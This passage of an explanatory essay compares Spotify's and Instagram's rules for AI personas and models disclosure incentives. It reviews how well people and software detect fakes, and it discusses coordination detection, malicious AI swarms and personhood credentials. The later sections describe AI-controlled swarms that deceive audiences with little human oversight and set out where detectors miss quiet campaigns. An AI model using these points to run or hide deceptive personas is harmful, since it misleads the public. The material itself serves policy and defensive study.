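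Spotify's rule gives artists even less reason to disclose early. Both versions of its badge reduce an artist's recommendations equally, so an artist caught hiding loses no more reach than one who disclosed, and *p* is roughly zero. In the half-reach example, disclosing would then be the better choice only above a detection rate of about 86%. That figure assumes that listeners think less of an artist with the "Likely AI Persona" badge than of one who disclosed. If they treat the two badges alike, *k* is 1, and disclosing leaves the artist worse off unless detection is certain. An artist whom Spotify catches can also remove the difference between the badges by confirming the one Spotify applied.

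### The most profitable penalty

Wu and colleagues then ask what penalty would maximise a platform's profit. They let *f* vary evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences care more about authenticity than others. Creators with the lowest *f* work by hand, those with the highest *f* use AI and disclose it, and those in between may conceal it.

The table applies the paper's formulas at three levels of AI quality. It uses the values from the paper's illustrations (60% detection, *k* = 0.8, a 30% commission and a cost of 0.5 for human-made items) and the assumption that AI halves production costs.

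| AI quality (*v*) | Most profitable penalty | Work by hand | Conceal AI | Disclose AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 32% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI is about as good as human work, the platform deters all concealment. Without a penalty, 26% of creators would hide their use of AI. A penalty of 0.11 is just enough to stop them: about half disclose instead, and the rest go back to working by hand. The platform gains from the return to handmade work because it earns a commission on engagement but gets no share of what creators save by using AI. It loses roughly a tenth as much on the creators who switch to disclosing, since viewers now always see the label.

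At an AI quality of 1.5, creators are more tempted to hide their use of AI, and the platform would need a penalty of 0.44 to stop them completely. That penalty would also drive away AI content that, at this quality, attracts more engagement than human content, so the platform settles for a smaller one that screens out only some concealers. At a quality of 2, it gives up penalties because catching good AI content mainly makes viewers value it less. Wu and colleagues find that if AI saves creators a lot of money, the platform skips the middle stage and drops its penalty abruptly.

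These are the best penalties for a platform that has already decided to require disclosure. According to the paper, requiring disclosure is profitable only when AI's quality and the savings from it are both moderate. In the last two rows of the table, the platform would earn more by not requiring disclosure and labelling the AI content it detected.

Compared with that alternative, required disclosure always lowers creators' total surplus, which is their earnings minus their production costs. In the first row, the platform's income rises by about 5% and creators' surplus falls by about 11%. Creators who disclose their AI use now get the label every time, whereas the platform would previously have missed 40% of AI items, and those who hide it face the penalty and the loss of trust. Disclosure also reduces how much unlabeled AI content viewers see, but it improves average content quality only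 if AI content is worse than human work.

### Profit and harm

In the model, the platform seeks only revenue and an undetected item harms no one, so the model is not advice to stop penalising hidden personas once AI gets good enough. If "Dr. John Valentine" persuades a million people to watch a video about soaking their feet in hydrogen peroxide, that engagement still counts as a success in the model.

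Counting even a moderate harm from hidden items changes the result. In the last row, 77% of creators conceal their use of AI and the platform misses 40% of those, so about 31% of all items are AI-made without viewers knowing. Full deterrence would cut the platform's income by about 7%. If each hidden item also cost the platform at least 29% of what it earns from a human-made one, the platform would do better with full deterrence than with no penalty. The harm from most hidden music might fall below that level, while the harm from false medical advice could be far above it.

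The fall in creators' surplus includes the losses of honest people who used AI to save time, but also the profits that creators can no longer make by passing off an invented doctor as a real person. Few people would count those lost profits as a loss to society.

The paper also finds that once AI content is good enough, better detection lowers the platform's profit under a disclosure rule. If real platforms behave like the one in the model, they would have little financial reason to improve their detectors. Real platforms do have other reasons, including regulators and users who might leave.

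The model also deals with the use of AI in single items, whereas a persona is a long-term project that can earn money elsewhere. Losing reach would still hurt someone who sells supplements through an invented doctor, but withholding advertising payments would not give that person any more reason to disclose. Viewers in the model also take unlabelled items at face value however many creators disclose. If unlabelled accounts instead become more believable as labelling spreads, hiding the use of AI becomes more valuable.

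### What creators have done so far

The behaviour of real creators fits parts of the model. The best test would be the share of personas whose operators disclose before a platform catches them, but nobody seems to have published that figure. Hutchinson reports that not all creators followed Instagram's labelling requirement for posts before December 2026, and that Instagram expects more labelling now that it has stepped up enforcement. That prediction dates from the day of the announcement and concerns posts, so it is little help in estimating how many operators will turn on the profile label.

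The best figures on disclosure come from AI Forensics' August 2025 study of TikTok accounts that used AI agents. Creators disclosed AI in 42% of the posts, while TikTok labelled only 1%. If creators faced a 1% chance of getting caught, and the other values in the example stayed the same, disclosure would benefit only those whose viewers lost less than half a percent of their interest.

So the model probably underestimates how willing some people are to disclose. They may want to be honest or to follow the rules, and some have an audience that enjoys AI content. They may also have overestimated how well TikTok could detect AI content. But most posts carried no disclosure, and these accounts were not necessarily synthetic personas.

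Spotify's figures are harder to interpret. The thousands of badged profiles that Stereogum reports include both artists who disclosed and artists whom Spotify identified. A researcher could count the two versions of the badge profile by profile, but the count could overstate voluntary disclosure, because some artists may confirm the badge only after Spotify has applied it.

In its August announcement, Spotify said artists were submitting tens of thousands of AI Credits a day to tell listeners how they used AI to make a song. The company hoped for "a similar level of self disclosure" from personas. The comparison is not very convincing, because a persona that discloses loses recommendations by default, and Spotify announced no such loss for artists who submit AI Credits. The daily total also doesn't show what share of artists who used AI disclosed it.

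According to the music site Nialler9, the artist Fenix spent two months denying in interviews that the song "Rubberz" was AI-generated. The site says the song is on record as the first fully AI-generated track to reach a major US chart. A producer who listened closely, a technology publication that analysed the audio and the AI company whose tool had made the song eventually exposed it. Nialler9 argues that voluntary disclosure relies on the good faith of the people with the most to gain from hiding. The temptation to hide AI use should be greatest with a hit song, but one case can't show how many artists would hide it.

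Creators with much less at stake also hide their use of AI. LeeYouk interviewed two creators before designing a new disclosure system. One made finance and economics posts for an Instagram magazine connected to a Korean broadcaster, and had used AI to extend images to fit the page. This creator had not disclosed the edits, partly because they seemed minor and partly because the creator worried that viewers would think the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. The other, an artist who used AI only for planning and early sketches, recalled a backlash against an animator who had used it to adjust colours.

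These are only two people, and neither ran a synthetic persona. But the interviews suggest that creators decide based on the *f* they expect, which may differ from the real one. If a creator believes a label will halve a post's value when it would really cut it by a tenth, the detection rate needed for disclosure rises from 21% to 63% under the more generous rule. The 7 to 8% fall in likes that researchers found on TikTok suggests some creators may be too pessimistic. A platform could publish figures on how labelled accounts perform, which would take little effort and might persuade some of them.

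LeeYouk's system is meant to make disclosure more attractive by letting creators explain what they used AI for and build up a visible record of honesty. In a test with 15 creators and 15 viewers, the creators said the system helped them explain their decisions precisely. Viewers used the records when deciding whom to trust, but thinking well of a disclosure did not consistently make them trust the content. This approach might suit the magazine creator, but it offers little to the creator of an invented doctor, because an honest explanation would reveal that the doctor does not exist.

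### The case for each rule

Instagram's rule gives creators the stronger incentive to disclose. An operator whose audience doesn't mind AI loses almost nothing by adding the label, and each one who adds it leaves Instagram more time to look for those who don't. ContentGrip already advises brands that work with AI personas to check that the label is on and to plan campaigns around it. The advice comes from a company that sells content marketing and doesn't show that brands have followed it, but it is what one would expect if the rule gave respectable businesses a reason to comply.

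A rule that leads more creators to disclose can still leave more people deceived. Suppose the earlier persona deceives 600,000 people, a label corrects 40% of them, and demotion cuts reach by 70%. Suppose also that every operator discloses under Instagram's rule and none does under Spotify's, which is the most favorable case for Instagram. Each persona then deceives 360,000 people on Instagram. On Spotify, it deceives 108,000 if the platform finds it and 600,000 if not. Spotify's average is lower than Instagram's if it finds more than about 49% of the personas.

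If the label corrects only 11% of deceived viewers, as in the news-photo experiment, a fully compliant persona on Instagram still deceives 534,000 viewers. Spotify's rule would then do better than Instagram's if it detected more than about 15% of personas. Instagram's success at getting operators to disclose therefore reduces deception substantially only if the label changes what viewers believe.

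Spotify could exceed both detection rates among the artists with the largest audiences, because it reviews those artists first instead of waiting for them to disclose. It also plans to let listeners report suspected personas.

The better argument for Spotify's rule may be a preference for human musicians, which has nothing to do with deception. Instagram's rule doesn't limit how much of the feed labelled personas can take up. If their share of recommended views in some niche rose from 10% to 50%, human creators' share would fall from 90% to 50%, even if every viewer knew who was real. A platform that wants people to be able to build careers has a reason to prevent this, just as a radio station might play only local bands without accusing other bands of dishonesty.

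Spotify's choice disadvantages people like Telisha Jones, who writes the lyrics for Xania Monet, and listeners who prefer a good AI singer to a dull human one. Whether that is fair depends on what recommendations are for. If their only purpose is to give people what they enjoy, a platform would have little reason to demote a persona whose fans know it is synthetic.

Spotify could pursue its aim and still give creators some reason to disclose their personas by treating hidden personas worse than declared ones. For example, it could withhold royalties as well as recommendations from any hidden persona it detected. In the half-reach example, if a detected persona earned nothing, disclosing would earn more on average than hiding once the detection rate passed 55%, compared with 86% when hiding carries no extra penalty. But a human singer whom Spotify mistook for a persona would lose her royalties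 too.

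## What still works when personas cannot be told from people?

Whether Spotify's rule prevents more deception than Instagram's depends largely on how many personas each platform can find. Viewers' ability to spot personas matters too, because someone who can see that a doctor is artificial hardly needs a label. In recent tests, the scores of people and software have ranged from worse than chance to above 90%, depending on what they had to judge.

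### What people can tell

People have done best with faces. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each. Half were real photographs, and half were AI versions of real portraits, made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants got 85.2% right on average, though people on phones did 3.65 points worse than people on computers. Age made a bigger difference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, report accuracy of 88.5% for people in their 20s and 65.9% for people in their 60s. If an invented doctor's customers are mostly older people on phones, the overall average overstates how well they can detect a fake portrait.

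Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a much lower figure, 54%, from 165 people. That test used 120 deliberately difficult images, which probably explains much of the gap. Someone running a persona also chooses which pictures to publish, so the harder test may be closer to what viewers face.

Voices are harder to judge. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), 300 listeners heard short clips and correctly identified 60.8% of the cloned voices and 67.4% of the real ones, and they did better with longer clips. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many other studies put accuracy between 60% and 80%, though one found only 16% for clips that mixed real and fake speech. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), people correctly judged 37.5% of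 scam call recordings. Their sensitivity was about zero, so they could not hear a difference, rather than hearing one and mislabeling the voices.

A synthetic persona does not have to imitate a real person, and a voice invented by software may be easier to detect than a clone. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) found that listeners took clones for human 58% of the time and real voices 62% of the time. In a separate experiment, listeners took invented voices for human 41% of the time and real voices 81% of the time. But the researchers collected these judgments in October 2024 and tested speech, so the results may not apply to a singer like Sienna Rose.

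Short texts give readers little evidence of who wrote them. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), people correctly judged 61.2% of tweets when the AI ones came from a standard language model, but only 53.9% when they came from a model with extra training. Conversation does not necessarily help, even though people can ask questions. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants chatted with a human and an AI for five minutes and then decided which was which. They picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona. A fan who exchanges messages with a persona may therefore come away more convinced that it is real.

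All these people knew they were looking for AI, but someone scrolling through Instagram usually isn't looking for it. But a suspicious viewer can also look beyond a single clip. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026), which studies a Reddit forum where people pool their judgments, notes that earlier research mostly used fixed examples and explicit tests. The signs that Sienna Rose was not real included that she gave no concerts and released 45 tracks in about ten weeks, which nobody could have learned from one song.

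### What software can tell

The simplest evidence that an AI tool made a file is a marker in the file's metadata. The marker works only if the tool writes it, it stays in the file and the platform reads it. In the September upload audit, platforms labelled only 61% of files.

A watermark is a pattern that the generator builds into the pixels or sound, so it can remain when a platform strips the metadata. The platform can detect a watermark only if the generator's maker added one and provides a way to read it. With both methods, a mark is good evidence that AI was involved, but its absence means little because some tools don't add one.

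Classifiers look for traces of AI in the content itself, so they do not need the generator's maker to cooperate. Kim and colleagues summarise earlier research in which specialised classifiers did well on images from familiar generators, but worse on post-processed images or images from new generators. A platform's detection rate can therefore fall with each new generator until the platform updates its classifier.

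General-purpose AI models may adapt better. Kim and colleagues gave 19 of them four labelled examples, then tested them on 198 portraits from the human experiment. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, scoring 92.8%, which works out to 17 misses among 132 AI portraits and one false alarm among 66 real photographs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but misclassified 15 of the real photographs (22.7%) as AI. At that rate, about 223,000 of the 980,000 human accounts in the earlier example would be misclassified.

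Even GPT-5.6 Sol's single false alarm is only slightly reassuring, because with only 66 real photographs its true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 8%. The portraits also came from generators a year older than the model. The answers depended partly on the examples the researchers supplied. Across the 19 models, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once over six runs.

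A platform can also pool evidence from all of an account's posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) describes a system that scores each of a user's tweets for signs of AI writing, then uses summaries such as the average score and the share of high scores to help decide whether AI runs the account. If the errors are independent, pooling four equally informative posts would double the sensitivity of one. But posts by one person tend to share a style, so a detector that misclassifies one may misclassify them all. A real person who has AI rewrite every post could also score much the same as a bot.

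### Why labels and demotion weaken together

A platform must detect an undisclosed persona before it can label it or demote it for being synthetic. In the first section's formula, the benefit of each tool is proportional to the detection rate. If that rate fell from 90% to 20%, both tools would lose 78% of their benefit. The example label would prevent 48,000 deceptions per persona instead of 216,000, and the example demotion would prevent 84,000 instead of 378,000.

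Torres (2026) points out in *Instagram and Facebook Will Penalize Unlabeled Realistic AI Content* that labels also rely on honest users. Dishonest users have less reason to disclose as their chance of getting caught falls.

The platform can try to keep its detection rate up by acting on weaker suspicions, but it will then flag more real people. How bad this trade-off is depends on the judge's sensitivity, *d′*, which is the gap between the judge's average suspicion of AI items and of real items, measured in standard deviations. When *d′* is zero, the judge is guessing. If suspicion of AI items and of real items follows normal distributions with equal spread, the share of AI items caught is Φ(*d′* − *z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *z* is the cut-off for acting. The cut-off is 2.05 if the platform accepts wrongly flagging 2% of real items, and 3.09 if it accepts 0.1%.

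| Judge and material | *d′* | AI items caught at 2% false positives | AI items caught at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, portraits | 3.41 | 91% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, portraits | 3.13 | 86% | 52% |
| People in their 20s, portraits | 2.41 | 64% | 25% |
| Listeners, cloned voices | 0.73 | 9% | 1% |
| Guessing | 0 | 2% | 0.1% |

The portrait sensitivities come from Kim and colleagues, and the voice sensitivity follows from the accuracy Barrington and colleagues report. The percentages are illustrative, since real suspicion scores may not follow bell curves. But if personas become as hard to detect as cloned voices, even a platform willing to flag one real person in 50 would miss about nine in ten personas.

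A persona that labelling misses may gain a little credibility, but a real person whom a platform wrongly demotes loses reach and perhaps income. A platform that uses only labels might therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than one that also demotes.

A platform can't count on viewers or reviewers to correct its mistakes. Mitrevska and colleagues found no clear difference in brain responses to AI and real faces, and concluded that viewers have little basis for rejecting a wrong label. This conclusion seems too strong for their experiment, because people reliably recognised the AI faces it used, but it would apply to a convincing persona. Gao, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of AI-Generated Content*, cite a study of fake LinkedIn profiles in which the apparent demographic identity of the person shown biased human reviewers' decisions.

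### Demotion for conduct

Platforms can demote accounts for what they do without having to determine whether they are real people. Many already have rules for this. Gao and colleagues examined the policies of 40 social media platforms in 2025 and found that just over two thirds explicitly covered AI-generated content. These policies dealt mostly with disclosure and with AI content that broke rules that already applied to everyone.

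A limit on mass posting is the easiest kind of conduct rule to apply. If a music service recommended at most one new track per artist per week, it would have recommended at most ten of the 45 tracks Sienna Rose released in ten weeks, whether or not she was a real person. The cap would also hold back an unusually productive human, and it would do little about someone with dozens of artist profiles.

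Rules against fraud don't depend on identity either. Deezer withholds royalties for fake streams of AI tracks, and it could do the same for a human band that bought fake plays. An unauthorised supplement is a problem whether the doctor in the video is invented or licensed. But someone has to check the product or the claim, which can take longer than checking a face. A persona that only pretends to be human also may not break any of these rules.

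Coordination is the most promising signal when one operator runs many personas. Detection software looks for accounts that post similar things or act at similar times more often than chance would explain. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) tested this by adding invented campaigns of five to 20 channels to real data from 195 public Telegram channels, so the researchers knew which channels belonged to each campaign. That is rarely known on a real platform.

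Each simple detector caught only the kind of campaign it was designed for. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did much better when campaign channels promoted their story four times a day. With its threshold set to catch 80% of the campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary ones.

Quieter campaigns were much harder to find. In the hardest case, catching 80% of the campaign's channels meant wrongly flagging 16.6% of ordinary ones, or roughly 30 ordinary channels to catch eight from a ten-channel campaign. The detector wrongly flagged 30% of alternative-geopolitics channels but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones, though there were only eight Israeli channels. Channels at risk of being wrongly flagged tended to repeat the same sources as each other. Demoting everything this detector flagged would have penalised some political communities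 much more than others.

A tight group of accounts is also weak evidence that someone is directing them. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) studied 26 datasets from known influence operations. They could almost always find a group that acted together unusually often, whether or not it was the operation. They therefore compared each pair of accounts with a model of what independent users would do, given habits such as being active in the evening or reacting to viral posts. The results depended heavily on which habits the model included.

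Their theory also shows why larger groups are easier to find. Suppose *k* out of *n* accounts are working together, and each pair of accounts gets a score for how surprising its timing is. An exhaustive search can find the group if its pairs score, on average, more than about 2√(ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) standard deviations above chance. Among 100,000 accounts, this threshold is 2.0 for a group of ten and 0.53 for a group of 100. Combining four independent kinds of evidence, such as shared links and reply times, would halve both thresholds. Exhaustive searches are impractical at this scale, so the methods platforms can run may need a stronger signal.

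For the same reason, this method cannot find a persona that works alone, such as "Dr. John Valentine", a single account that reached more than 1.3 million followers. It would be better suited to finding the two dozen AI-generated men who promoted the dating app Goose.

Real people also coordinate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that not all coordinated patterns come from manipulation. Fans promoting a new album or residents opposing a road could easily produce them. A platform might reasonably demote such a group's posts if they flood everyone's feed, but it would be wrong to call the group fake. Conduct rules therefore need notices and appeals too.

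### When the personas form a swarm

The strongest case for looking at conduct involves many personas that AI coordinates. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, a policy article in *Science*, define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep persistent identities and memories
- pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content
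- adapt to people's responses as they happen
- need little human oversight
- can work across several platforms.

A swarm of personas could make an unpopular opinion look widely held. If 500 apparently unconnected neighbours support a proposal, people may take this as evidence in its favour, even if one operator runs all 500. Labelling one of them would barely weaken the impression of a majority.

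Schroeder and colleagues propose continuous monitoring for unusual coordination, with public audits. They prefer this to judging what posts say because platforms then don't have to decide what is true. They also suggest discounting synthetic engagement in rankings and offering users an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets people hide or down-rank them. They expect attackers to adapt, so they aim to make manipulation more expensive rather than to stop all of it.

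The evidence that swarms change what people believe is much weaker than the evidence that they are technically possible. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that Russia's human-run 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. Their argument that AI could overcome the limits of such campaigns is a forecast, as is researchers' warning in the Guardian's *Experts warn of threat to democracy from 'AI bot swarms'* (Booth, Schroeder and Kunst, 2026) that the technology could disrupt the 2028 US presidential election. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) reports that coordinated AI agents shifted a group's beliefs in a simulation, but simulated people may be easier to influence than real ones.

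Critics also question how far swarms have spread. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, says the components are emerging but nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use. It distinguishes these swarms from groups of synthetic personas that humans still direct. The difference may not matter much to a platform, since both can leave traces of coordination.

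The blog post *ai swarms and the myth of the online public square* argues that the *Science* article confuses visibility with belief. A swarm that makes a topic trend has changed what people see and talk about, but perhaps not what they think. This is a fair criticism of any study that counts only posts or views, but swarms may still affect belief. Researchers could test this by showing some people real opinions and others the same opinions with a false majority added.

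Swarms could also make it harder to tell campaigns from ordinary users. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated version of Telegram in which AI wrote the ordinary posts too. These posts were so similar that the detectors could no longer pick out the campaigns. Some simulated channels that picked up a campaign's story also looked like part of the campaign. A real platform might wrongly demote people whom a swarm had persuaded.

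### Marking people and camera-made images

A platform can also mark only what it knows to be real. Spotify does this with its Verified by Spotify badge, which marks an artist as "a real human presenting themselves authentically". CBS News' *Spotify's new badge identifies human artists, as AI music floods in* lists some of the evidence that Spotify looks for, including concert dates, merchandise and linked social media accounts. Spotify can check this evidence without having to distinguish AI work from human work.

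Marking humans instead of personas also changes who is harmed by a mistake. Suppose the platform verifies 90 of the humans in the earlier niche of 100 human accounts and 100 personas. An unmarked account then has a 9% chance of being human (10 out of 110), compared with 91% when the platform labelled 90 of the personas instead. A persona that the platform overlooks therefore gains credibility under labelling but loses it under verification, as do the ten unverified humans.

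Those ten are likely to include newcomers, who have not had time to collect the evidence. Spotify says it has verified hundreds of thousands of artists, most of them independent, which suggests the badge is not just for stars. But CBS News reports that some authentic artists may not get it at first. A musician who records at home under a pseudonym might never play concerts or sell merchandise, and linking a personal account could reveal who they are.

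The best evidence that such marks affect viewers comes from Pennycook and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, in which marking some true headlines as verified removed the extra belief in unmarked ones. People might respond differently to a badge for artists. If they assumed that Spotify hadn't yet checked an unverified singer, a persona would lose little by lacking the badge.

Verification also does not show who made the music. A real singer with a concert history could upload entirely AI-generated songs, and the badge would still be accurate. Someone could also pay a real person to appear as the artist. The face would then be real, but listeners would still be deceived about who created the songs.

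Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label marks images instead of people. In principle, a camera can support such a label by cryptographically signing each picture it takes, which lets a platform check where the file came from and whether it has changed since. The Content Credentials standard can carry this kind of record. The platform then needs no classifier, but it needs cameras that sign their files and software that preserves the signature. Real photographs from older phones would not get the label, and edited ones might not either.

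A camera label is more useful for a news photograph than for a persona. It can show that a picture of a flood did not come from an image generator. On a doctor's profile, it would show only that a camera took the picture, which could be of an actor in a white coat.

### Proving that a person exists

Badges like Spotify's require some public presence, whereas a personhood credential is meant to show that its holder is a real person without revealing which one. In the system that *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes, a person first enrols with an issuer, which checks that they exist and have not enrolled before. They can then use the credential on many services through a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A service can also check how often someone has used the credential there, so it could limit how many accounts each person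 has.

Proof-of-personhood credentials work equally well however convincing AI becomes, because nobody has to judge a face or a voice. They depend instead on how the issuer enrols people. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) compares several enrolment methods. World, a private company, scans people's irises and says it has verified about 18 million people. That is a large number for a new system but well under 1% of the world's population, and many people will not want to give a company an iris scan.

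Porcelli proposes using the digital identity wallets that every EU country must offer its residents for free. A person would use the wallet to show their identity data to one issuer, which would give them a limited number of anonymous tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, so it can't trace them later. The person's browser sends a token when a website requests one, and the token shows the site only that a person vouches for the visitor.

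The proposal uses existing law and standards, but it is still only a design. The limit on tokens works only if a wallet prevents one person from enrolling several times under different pseudonyms, and Porcelli says this feature is not yet available. The proposal would also exclude anyone without an EU wallet, unless other countries had equivalents. Schroeder and colleagues, who call proof of humanity "no panacea", note that millions of people online have no identification. They also warn that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and suggest letting verified people post anonymously. Personhood credentials could allow that if the issuer is trustworthy and governments don't demand more information later.

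People can also lend, sell or lose their credentials. Schroeder and colleagues mention hijacked accounts and recommend checking people again from time to time. Porcelli cites Idena, an earlier system that verified people through tests they all took at the same time. Some participants rented out their access to others who controlled many identities.

Limiting each person to one account still helps when credentials can be rented, because each extra account then costs money. Suppose a credential rents for $20 a month. Someone running 25 personas that each bring in $500 a month would pay $480 for the 24 extra credentials, out of $12,500 in income, and would probably carry on. Someone running 10,000 spam accounts that each earn $1 a month would pay about $200,000 a month to earn $10,000. The credentials would therefore work best against large numbers of low-value accounts, which includes many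 spam networks and perhaps some swarms, but a government that wanted to influence an election might be willing to pay.

The main limitation of credentials against synthetic personas is that the operator is usually a real person. Whoever runs "Dr. Marlon Campbell" could enrol honestly, get one credential and use it for the account. The platform would correctly conclude that a human was responsible for the account, but viewers might think that human was Dr. Campbell. Porcelli similarly points out that a person may vouch for a web page that a machine wrote. Displaying the credential as a badge could make the persona more believable.

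The platform could instead keep the credential hidden from users and use it only to limit how many accounts one person runs and to stop banned users from returning under new names. Telisha Jones could then keep both her own profile and Xania Monet's if the limit were two or more. Listeners would not learn from the hidden credential that Monet is synthetic, so Jones or the platform would still have to label the profile.

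For an invented doctor, it is more useful to verify the medical qualification. *Personhood credentials* suggests that holders could combine their credential with others, such as proof of where they went to college. A platform could require anyone who gives medical advice as a doctor to prove they hold a licence, without making them publish their name. Dr. Valentine would fail this check even if nobody could tell he was an AI avatar, and so would a human actor playing a doctor. A licensed physician could pass and still give bad advice. The platform would also have to recognise licences from many countries and decide which videos count as medical advice.
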